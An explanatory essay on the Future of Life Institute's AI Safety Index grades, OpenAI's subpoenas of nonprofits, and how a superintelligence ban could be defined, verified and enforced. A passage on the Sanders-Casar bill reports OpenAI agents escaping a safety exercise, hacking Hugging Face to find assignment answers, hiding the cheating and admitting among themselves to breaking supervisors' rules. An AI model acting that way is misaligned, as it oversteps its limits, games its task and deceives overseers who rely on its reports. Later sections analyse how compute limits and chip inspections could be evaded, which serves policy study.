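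Tegmark presented the grades as a public service. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), he said FLI wanted to give people "a clear picture of where these AI labs stand". He told IEEE Spectrum that the purpose was "not to shame anybody" (quoted in the forum post *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*).

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies. FLI's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, mostly from public documents. They also sent each company 35 questions about matters companies seldom disclose, such as how they protect whistleblowers. Seven reviewers then gave grades from A+ (4.3 points) to F. They were Stuart Russell, Zeng Yi, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sharon Li, Robert Trager and Sneha Revanur. Each graded only the domains in their field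 and decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades in each of the six domains, then averaged the domain scores.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | D+ | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Meta | F | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D- (0.88) | Yes |
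| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- (0.87) | No |
| xAI | D- | F (0.65) | No |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.47) | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's grade, because taking part is one of the indicators and the answers supply evidence missing from the public record. The Index therefore measures openness towards FLI as well as safety, and the grades don't show how much each contributes.

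Averaging also hides the low scores in existential safety, the subject FLI cares about most, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company did better than a D+ in it, and six of the nine failed. Anthropic's D+ was worth between 1.3 and 1.7 points. If it had no plan at all and the reviewers had given it zero, its average would have fallen from 2.66 to about 2.4, which is still a C+, the best grade in the industry.

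FLI chose the reviewers for their expertise and the "absence of conflicts of interest". That protects against reviewers who favour a company, but not against those who share FLI's opinions. Russell and Zeng had signed the 2023 pause letter, and Revanur founded Encode, which, then called Encode Justice, had joined FLI that year in lobbying Congress for licensing. If such reviewers grade every company strictly, the ranking is more trustworthy than the grades.

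One indicator is whether a company has endorsed FLI's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, so companies can lose marks for disagreeing with the organisation that grades them. If the ten indicators in that domain counted equally, this one would make up a sixtieth of the overall grade, or at most 0.07 points. That is a small effect, but it could change a letter grade, since OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points.

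Tegmark had hoped that grades would drive a "race to the top", a phrase the Future of Life Institute (FLI) used with the summer 2025 edition. The highest score was 2.64 in that edition and 2.66 a year later. The second- and third-place scores rose by 0.18 and 0.25, which is some progress, although FLI added indicators and changed the panel slightly between the editions. Meta's rise from an F in 2024 is more striking. It has since published a safety framework, but regulations in Europe and California were also pushing companies to do that.

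The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached set danger limits. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quoted Tegmark's response: "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff."

### OpenAI's subpoenas

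By then OpenAI, one of the graded companies, had used a court case to demand FLI's records. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI over its conversion from a nonprofit into a for-profit business, and the company suspected that he was also behind some of the nonprofits that opposed the change. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI served subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents) on at least seven of them during 2025. FLI confirmed that it received one on 2 October. Tegmark had received another personally in August.

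Many of the subpoenas covered much more than Musk. OpenAI asked the nonprofits for the names of everyone who had ever funded them and for all their documents and communications about OpenAI's restructuring. It asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, a California AI safety law. Anthony Aguirre told Field that the subpoenas to FLI were also "quite broad" and that FLI remained "laser-focused" on its mission.

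Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was defending itself against a competitor who wanted to damage it. Encode had filed a brief in the case against the restructuring, and Kwon said the other groups had also seemed to oppose it and could in theory have Musk's backing. According to The Decoder, he said the subpoenas were meant to uncover conflicts of interest and were not a lawsuit against Encode.

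Kwon's explanation is more convincing for FLI than for most of the others. Musk had paid for FLI's first grants, and FLI told the White House in March 2025 that he still advised it, so it was fair to ask about his money. It was much less fair to ask the Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee that had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. But Kwon's explanation doesn't show why OpenAI needed every donor's name or documents about a state law. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, called such requests "really oppressive" when the target is a nonprofit, because even fighting them is expensive. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

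In August a judge also expressed doubts, saying she was reconsidering an earlier decision to let OpenAI investigate Musk's attempt to buy the company, "having seen the scope" of its demands. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported on 29 August that a magistrate judge had blocked further inquiries into the $97.4 billion offer for the time being. FLI received its own subpoena five weeks later.

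The lawsuit ended on 18 May 2026. A jury in Oakland, California, took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Their verdict also has no bearing on whether Musk was using any nonprofit as a front.

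The subpoenas harmed at least one recipient. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, tried to buy legal insurance afterwards and every insurer turned him down. FLI, with a staff of more than 35, could handle a subpoena more easily. The subpoena evidently did not stop FLI's campaign, since it launched its call to prohibit superintelligence 20 days later.

### Elon Musk on both sides

Musk has been FLI's donor, its most famous signatory and the owner of a company it grades. Besides the $10 million he gave FLI in 2015, he put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. He testified that his worries began with a 2015 meeting with Google's Larry Page, who he said called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that this was why OpenAI exists. OpenAI's lawyer instead told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and resented the company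 for succeeding without him.

Musk launched xAI within four months of signing the 2023 pause letter, which some critics had already described as aimed mainly at OpenAI. No evidence has emerged that he shaped the letter, and most of FLI's later conduct counts against the critics' theory. FLI gave xAI a D- in 2024 and an F in 2026, when the company failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition. The reviewers found no sign that xAI had a meaningful safety team, while OpenAI, the rival Musk was suing, came second.

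Musk also harmed FLI because anyone who wanted to dismiss its warnings about AI could point out that its best-known supporter was racing to build the same technology. He did not sign the October 2025 Statement, which removed that embarrassment but also showed that someone could fear superintelligence for ten years, fund research against it and still refuse to stop. In September 2026, however, the Associated Press counted him with Dario Amodei and Sam Altman among the technology leaders at odds with President Trump over oversight, so he hasn't simply joined the opponents of regulation.

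### From "would like a pause" to "cannot be trusted"

In 2023 FLI wrote that the laboratories "themselves would like a pause". On this view, the executives were caught in a race that none of them could quit on their own, and they needed help to stop together.

Aguirre still made much the same argument in May 2026. Anthropic had built Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws without human guidance, and had decided against a general release. Aguirre objected that the decision had been left to Anthropic, though FLI did not dispute the decision itself. He said "no single company should have the discretion" to release a system that could wreak havoc on the economy. *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" and that FLI was ready to work with industry on a review before release.

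Four months later, on 24 September, Aguirre was harsher and offered the companies no partnership. He wrote that they had "already lost control of their products" and that new incidents showed almost daily that they "cannot be trusted to self-regulate". He demanded criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and asked how many people had to get hurt before governments did their job.

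The threat of prosecution would suit the milder view as well as the harsher one. An executive who wants to slow down has to explain to investors why the company should let a competitor get ahead. If the law threatens every executive with prison, he can answer that the competitor is bound by it too. Criminal liability would therefore help executives who want to slow down, as well as deter reckless ones, provided that it applied in every country where the competitors work.

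Events in the summer of 2026 gave some support to each view. Within days of one another, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the chief executive of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But none offered to go first, and each wanted several well-funded companies in both the United States and China to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

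FLI was dismissive of these conditions in the July Index, although they resemble its own. Its 2023 letter had also asked for a verifiable pause that included all key actors. The main differences are that FLI wanted the pause to start immediately and wanted governments to impose it if the companies delayed. The Index also criticized the companies for not saying what would end a pause or who would decide. That criticism is correct, but it applies nearly as well to FLI's October 2025 Statement, which sets conditions for ending a ban but doesn't say who would judge whether they had been met.

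### Support in both directions

FLI and the companies still supported each other on particular points. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models and threatened to invoke a Cold War law to get it. *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* (Ford, 2026) reported that Anthropic refused because it feared the military would use them for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The next day, in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark "highly" commended Anthropic, OpenAI and researchers across the industry for defending human control over killing. He also asked legislators to write the companies' limits into law, so that basic rights would not depend on "a company's internal policy".

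But *DoW vs. Anthropic*, the Future of Life Institute's newsletter on the dispute, also questioned whether the company was abandoning its own safety pledge. In July the Index's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the model, but that the use did not violate his company's limits because a human made the final decision. His reply illustrates why Tegmark wanted a law, since a company that sets its own limits also decides what counts as breaking them and may not know how its model was used.

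Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft is a weaker example of agreement. He signed the 2026 Pro-Human Declaration, which includes a ban on superintelligence, although he was already trying to build one. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop work on any system that might "run away from us" (*Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence*, 2025). That pledge lets Microsoft start work and decide for itself when to stop, whereas the declaration would prevent it from starting. Signatories endorse only the declaration's "spirit", which may be how he reconciled the two.

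Some employees went further than their employers by supporting a bill to ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) named two supporters inside the companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and objected to the gamble, saying "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". FLI's own demand is milder,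 since it would allow superintelligence once its two conditions were met.

On the same day, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for common standards for testing models. Under the 2017 principles, developers were not to cut corners on safety standards, but those standards did not yet exist, so the executives were asking for something FLI's early programme had lacked. A common way to measure dangers would still be much weaker than the licences Aguirre demanded a day later, which would let a government refuse permission based on the results.

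Altman and Delangue petitioned together even though AI agents in an OpenAI test had hacked Delangue's company that summer. Aguirre noted that, after the hack, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". Because the accident happened during a test, a common standard would have to cover how companies contain a model while they test it, as well as what they measure.

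### Access and influence

FLI lost its influence over the heads of the AI laboratories. In 2017 it could bring the heads of rival laboratories to one conference and get some of them to sign its principles. No head of a leading American laboratory signed the 2025 Statement, and in 2026 FLI did not invite the industry to New Orleans. The loss matters less than it seems, because the promises FLI obtained through its earlier access required almost nothing of the companies.

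Inside information is harder to replace. FLI concedes in the Index that it cannot verify what companies report and must assume their official statements are true. It can't assess how well they protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. Companies still answer FLI's surveys, although it wants executives prosecuted. FLI sent out its latest survey on 20 April 2026, almost seven weeks after publishing a declaration that demanded criminal penalties, and five companies replied, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In December 2025, five of eight companies had replied (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*).

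In return, FLI could write demands without needing any company's approval, and it could recruit unions and churches that distrusted the industry. It also gained publicity, because a poor grade makes an easier news story than a paragraph about safety frameworks. TIME, CNBC, Fortune and IEEE Spectrum all covered the first Index.

FLI's influence on decisions is much harder to find. The clearest case of outside control over a powerful model came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos, within days of its release. FLI wants governments to have a similar power over releases. But the department acted under export-control rules and cited national security, and nothing in FLI's account connects the order to its campaign.

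Pressure from the companies' own staff may work better. An executive can ignore a D+ from an outside panel more easily than a protest from researchers who would be hard to replace, and a researcher who opposes the work can refuse to do it. But only a handful of employees have publicly endorsed a ban under their own names, and most of their colleagues have kept building AI systems.

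## Whether a ban on superintelligence can be defined, verified and enforced

A government that wanted to adopt FLI's October 2025 Statement would have to define the systems it was banning, find anyone building one, and make them stop. The Statement covers none of this, but two later texts do. One is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The other is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky work. The paper quotes FLI's Statement and describes "what such a prohibition could look like in practice".

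### Capability, compute, design or intent

A law can define a banned system by its abilities, the compute used to build it, its design or its maker's purpose.

People fear what AI systems can do, but ability is hard to define in law. Suppose regulators test a system on 1,000 mental tasks, and it beats an average adult at 900 of them, a typical professional at 600 and the world's best specialist at 200. Whether it "exceeds humans at most tasks" depends on which human the law means. Developers also can't measure a system's abilities until they have trained it, so to comply with a ban on developing certain abilities, they would have to predict what a training run will produce.

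A compute limit can be applied without predicting a model's abilities, because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins. But compute is a poor guide to danger. A huge weather model might exceed the limit while a smaller model that can plan a cyberattack stays under it.

The Pro-Human Declaration calls for a ban on systems designed to improve themselves or resist shutdown. That wording does not cover models that develop either tendency during training without being designed to.

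Intent is easy to prove while companies advertise it, as Sam Altman did when he called OpenAI a "superintelligence research company". But a company could stop using the word and continue the same research, or reach superintelligence without intending to. Criminal law also has a standard short of intent, recklessness, which covers people who know about a serious risk and take it anyway.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

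The bill combines most of these approaches. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is closer to AGI than to superintelligence in FLI's sense. The sponsors seem to have raised this threshold by the time they introduced the bill on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, an ability nobody could safely test.

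The ban on superintelligence would be permanent in that the bill sets no condition for ending it, but Congress could still repeal the law.

A separate pause would apply to systems that took 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations to train, about the level of GPT-4. It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who opposed the pause would therefore prolong it by refusing to staff the department. After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

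The broadest part of the bill concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in a libertarian magazine, counts six of these traits. They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, to hack into computers by getting around restrictions, to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them.

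The table applies each test to three systems: OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (from November 2026), DeepSeek-R1 (a Chinese model from 2025 that anyone can download) and AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins).

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | DeepSeek-R1 | AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's Statement: significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No | No | No |
| Bill's early summary: matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks | Probably | Arguable | No |
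| Bill as introduced: beats humans in most domains or tasks | Depends on which humans | Probably not | No |
| Bill's pause: 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more | Almost certainly | No | No |
| Bill's precursors: any one trait | Yes | Probably, since it can deceive | Possibly, if it could help design a biological weapon |
| MIRI's draft: new training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Almost certainly | Yes | No |
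| Pro-Human Declaration: designed to improve itself autonomously | Hard to prove | No | No |

FLI's definition covers no product on the market, so a ban that used it would cost companies little at first. But regulators might not learn that a system qualified until somebody had built it. The precursor test would let them act earlier, but it would also outlaw systems that companies already sell.

Reason drew that conclusion from the sponsors' press release, in which they wrote that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to "medical breakthroughs". Reason's conclusion and Casar's statement can both be true, because many narrow systems would remain legal but the best general models would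 not.

The sponsors had a good reason to include traits that exist today, because a definition limited to superintelligence would not have covered the agents in the Hugging Face attack, which they cited. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules.

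Sanders and Casar also wanted the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, a milder remedy than destroying every such model. This might work for hacking, if developers could train a model to refuse and prove that the refusal held. It is much less promising for AI research, because the skills that speed it up are mostly programming and mathematics. A model without those skills would be useless to customers who pay for a coding assistant.

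### When AI already helps to build AI

In November 2026 Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and proposed a "skinny bill" on that subject alone, which he thought might win Republican support. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill, but Reason found that the bill uses the term only once and does not define it.

His post came a day after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It examined performance data for released and unreleased models, compute and staffing records, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast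 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

These figures allow a rough estimate of AI's own contribution. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, so Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it. AI therefore makes the research about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). A prosecutor might call that "greatly" accelerating research, but a defence lawyer would point to METR's other figures. The overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. With the same 80% share, AI's own contribution would be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.1 times, or 1.3 with the other companies included. A court could not convict anyone on such a range unless Congress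 set a threshold and a way to measure it.

METR had more access than most regulators get, and it still could not settle the simpler question of whether Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called this "plausible", though it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

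A law could instead limit the share of research work that AI does. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it adopted, so this share is at least measurable. But it isn't a very good measure of how fast research is going. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, research goes only twice as fast. An AI that wrote no code but chose much better experiments might speed research up more.

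The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues avoids the gap that a definition of self-improvement would leave by restricting the research itself, whether people or machines do it. Governments would ban work that advances towards superintelligence, as they already restrict some research on nuclear and chemical weapons, but this would require them to police ideas. The agreement was also meant to stop progress before AI could automate AI research. METR's results suggest that some of this automation has already happened, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Scher and colleagues had warned that advances in AI could make their plan less effective. The agreement would let people keep using existing models, which they could also use for the banned research if inspectors didn't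 notice.

### How much inspectors would have to find

MIRI's draft starts with a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its Executive Council. New training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is strict enough to rule out new training runs the size of those for DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

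No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. If an H100 performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and spends half its time on useful work, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take a single chip about 23,000 days.

| Training run | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP (MIRI's monitoring begins) | 14 days | 6 hours | 3 minutes |
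| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (MIRI's ban) | 4 years | 23 days | 6 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (the Sanders-Casar pause) | 40 years | 8 months | 2 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP (the cap Anthony Aguirre proposed in 2025) | 4,000 years | 63 years | 8 months |

The 16-chip limit fits the ban well, because a violator with only 16 chips would need four years to break it, or perhaps two with faster, less precise arithmetic. But 63 groups of 16 chips would together form a cluster of about 1,000, for around $31 million. Training across separate sites is slower than in one building, though developers have done it with small models. Electricity use might not reveal the violators, because a thousand chips and their cooling draw a little over a megawatt, about as much as a thousand American homes and less than many factories. A site with 100,000 chips needs over a hundred megawatts and is much harder to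 hide.

If there were ten million such chips in the world and inspectors accounted for 99.99% of them, the missing thousand could still complete a banned run in just over three weeks. That run would use only a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's compute, so it would probably not produce anything close to superintelligence. No inspection system is likely to be that accurate. If inspectors missed 1%, the missing 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in eight months, but only if someone powered and connected them without being noticed. Verification is therefore more credible for the runs that matter most, and a low threshold leaves inspectors some room for error.

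### Tracking chips and checking their use

In MIRI's draft, intelligence agencies and police first locate existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports from owners, power consumption data, whistleblower tips and short-notice inspections. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors then check whether the chips at each monitored site are training new models or running old ones.

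Parts of this system already exist. The United States licenses exports of advanced chips, which creates a record of some buyers, although smugglers have moved restricted chips into China. European Union law requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This resembles the draft's rules for reporting training runs, but regulators depend heavily on the developer's own figures.

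There is no routine international inspection of AI data centres, and proposals for national inspection have not got far. A bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026 would let the Energy Department inspect data centres and subpoena their records, and would require it to publish a quarterly report on each one. The bill had made no progress since then, according to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*.

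On-chip verification mechanisms are mostly still at the research stage. Some current chips can send a cryptographically signed message that identifies the chip and the software it started with, a feature that manufacturers built so that cloud customers could trust rented machines. To verify a treaty, a chip would also have to report what kind of calculation it was doing and resist tampering by its owner, which may be a government that wants to cheat and has years to take the chip apart. Scher and colleagues expected the coalition to develop such chips and wanted inspectors to have continuous physical access in the meantime.

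Even honest inspections can reveal secrets. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", although METR was a guest and not a competitor. Chinese and American inspectors would see some of the same kinds of information in each other's laboratories. Scher and colleagues list leaks among the drawbacks of their plan. Counting chips reveals less to an inspector than reading a company's code, which is a good reason to rely on checks of compute where possible.

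### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Better algorithms would weaken MIRI's limit, as they would Aguirre's caps. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 2.5-fold every year, the rate Aguirre cited, an ability that takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>24</sup>, MIRI's limit, after about seven and a half years, or less than four if AI assistance doubled the speed of progress. The agreement is supposed to last for as long as alignment research needs, "potentially decades", so a fixed threshold would stop working long before the agreement ended.

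The Executive Council could lower the limit, but not indefinitely. One chip can perform 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in 23 days. A limit that low would require inspectors to watch individual chips in universities and small businesses, and eventually in homes. The restrictions on research are meant to slow improvements in algorithms so that the limit does not have to fall that far. They matter as much as the compute limits but are much harder to verify.

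Developers can also get round a limit on training by running a finished model for longer. A model with 100 billion parameters (adjustable values) uses roughly 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP for each fragment of text it produces. A chip can produce an answer of 1,000 fragments in less than half a second. If the model works through a million fragments before it answers, the same chip takes nearly seven minutes, but the answer to a hard problem may be far better.

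An inspector may also struggle to tell training a model from running one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and software adjusts the model to favour whatever worked. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which look like ordinary use. A company could use a site licensed for running models to generate millions of attempts, then train on the best ones elsewhere. Under Aguirre's accounting rule, both steps would count, but only if inspectors could trace the data between the sites.

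Limiting how chips are used would help more than lowering the limits on training. It would also affect far more people, because hospitals and software companies run models on the same chips that AI developers use.

### Penalties at home

Sanders and Casar compared their bill's maximum prison term, 20 years, to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them. A 2025 Senate bill would instead fine developers at least $1 million a day for avoiding federal tests, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. That minimum comes to $365 million a year, less than 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. A company that expected superintelligence to be worth trillions could treat the fine as a business expense, which its executives could not do with a prison sentence.

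Reason objected that the bill punishes reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The list of precursors gives this objection some force. Developers often can't predict which abilities a large model will have, so almost any executive who approves a large training run knows that one of the six precursors might appear. A prosecutor could then charge nearly all of these executives or choose which ones to charge. But if the law required proof of intent, an executive could escape it by never asking what a model might be able to do. A rule that made recklessness depend on skipping specified tests would be fairer than either.

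Sanders and Casar's bill would ban deployment inside a company as well as outside it, whereas the market exclusion that FLI demanded in September could not cover internal use. The United States can enforce that ban against the American companies at the frontier. Enforcement of the ban on possession is more doubtful, because thousands of people may already have copies of a model that anyone can download, and no department could find them all.

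The bill faces "long odds" in a Republican Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Some people who fear superintelligence also have reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI and wants a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi, gave the sponsors credit but preferred "a more measured approach".

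### Countries outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause in the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry and elsewhere oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would order the new department and the State Department to seek an agreement, but the pause would begin whether or not they had reached one. On Scher and colleagues' estimate, the two departments would have about six months before the United States began to lose its lead, unless other countries slowed down too.

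Coalition members would offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions on those that still refused. The coalition would have unusual power because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only one Dutch company, ASML, can supply. A country without its own chip industry could not easily replace those chips. But an embargo would not affect chips that had already arrived. A government with 100,000 of them could complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP every eight months until they wore out.

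Sanctions deter a country only if they would hurt it more than the violation would benefit it, and some leaders think superintelligence would be worth almost anything. Trump told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He was using "superintelligence" as his new name for AI in general, but a government that believed this about superintelligence in FLI's sense would accept years of poverty to get it. The harsher options are sabotage and war. Yudkowsky said in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb an illegal data centre. That threat might deter a small country, but it would be hard to believe if made against a nuclear power. The agreement would have to be attractive enough that neither China nor the United States, the two countries that matter most, wanted to leave.

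### Cloning, gene editing and weapons

In 2023 FLI cited human cloning and changes to the human germline, the genes people pass on to their children, as precedents for stopping a technology. It cited the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons as models.

As far as anyone knows, no cloned baby has been born, even though there has been very little enforcement against human cloning. Many countries ban it, but the United States has no federal ban, and the UN's 2005 declaration is not binding. The restraint has held mainly because few people want a clone. The method was also dangerous and unreliable, and the scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep needed 277 attempts to produce one lamb. By contrast, several of the world's richest companies want superintelligence and expect enormous profits from it.

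A single person can break a ban, as happened with germline editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Regulators had not caught him beforehand, but the harm was limited to a few children, and the punishment could still discourage others. With superintelligence, courts might not survive to punish the makers if the first system escaped human control.

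The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors, and it is the clearest warning for a ban on superintelligence. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. An anthrax leak from one of its military sites killed more than 60 people in 1979, and Moscow did not admit this until 1992. The United States rejected a proposed inspection system in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its biotechnology companies. AI companies would object to inspections for the same reason. Most countries seem to have kept to the convention anyway, but they gave up little by doing so, because germs are unreliable weapons that can infect the attacker's own troops.

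The control of nuclear weapons is the best precedent for MIRI's plan. More than 80 years after the first test, only nine countries have these weapons, even though they are extremely valuable. Making enriched uranium or plutonium takes large plants, and international inspectors check civilian ones. The United States also promised to defend many allies, which gave them less reason to build their own bombs. The system has failed several times. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in 1991, after which the inspectors gained wider powers. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb in 2006 despite heavy pressure.

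Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in that few factories can make them. But the compute needed for a given AI ability might fall a thousandfold in seven and a half years, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require the leading countries to stop developing it. That would be easier for them to accept before any of them had superintelligence.

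## FLI compared with PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI

Three other groups campaign to stop superintelligence, and each wants governments to step in earlier than FLI's October 2025 Statement would require. PauseAI is a volunteer movement best known for street protests. ControlAI is a nonprofit that lobbies legislators and has made the most progress in Britain. MIRI has drafted an agreement that would ban even new training runs much smaller than today's largest.

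### Four versions of a halt

PauseAI wants nobody to train general AI "more powerful than GPT-4" until people know how to build it safely and keep it under democratic control. FLI used the same phrase in its 2023 letter but did not define it. In a proposal dated 9 October, PauseAI (2024) gave three tests: more than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute, or abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. Developers could train a system that met any of the three only if they could guarantee its safety. PauseAI accepts that they may never be able to, which would make the pause permanent.

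DeepSeek-R1, with about 670 billion parameters, is under both numerical limits although it is clearly more capable than GPT-4. A regulator could have stopped it only under the third test, by predicting its abilities in advance. PauseAI also wants an international agency to approve training runs above a certain size, and suggests one billion parameters as an example. Models that small can run on a phone, so the agency would spend much of its time on universities and hobbyists.

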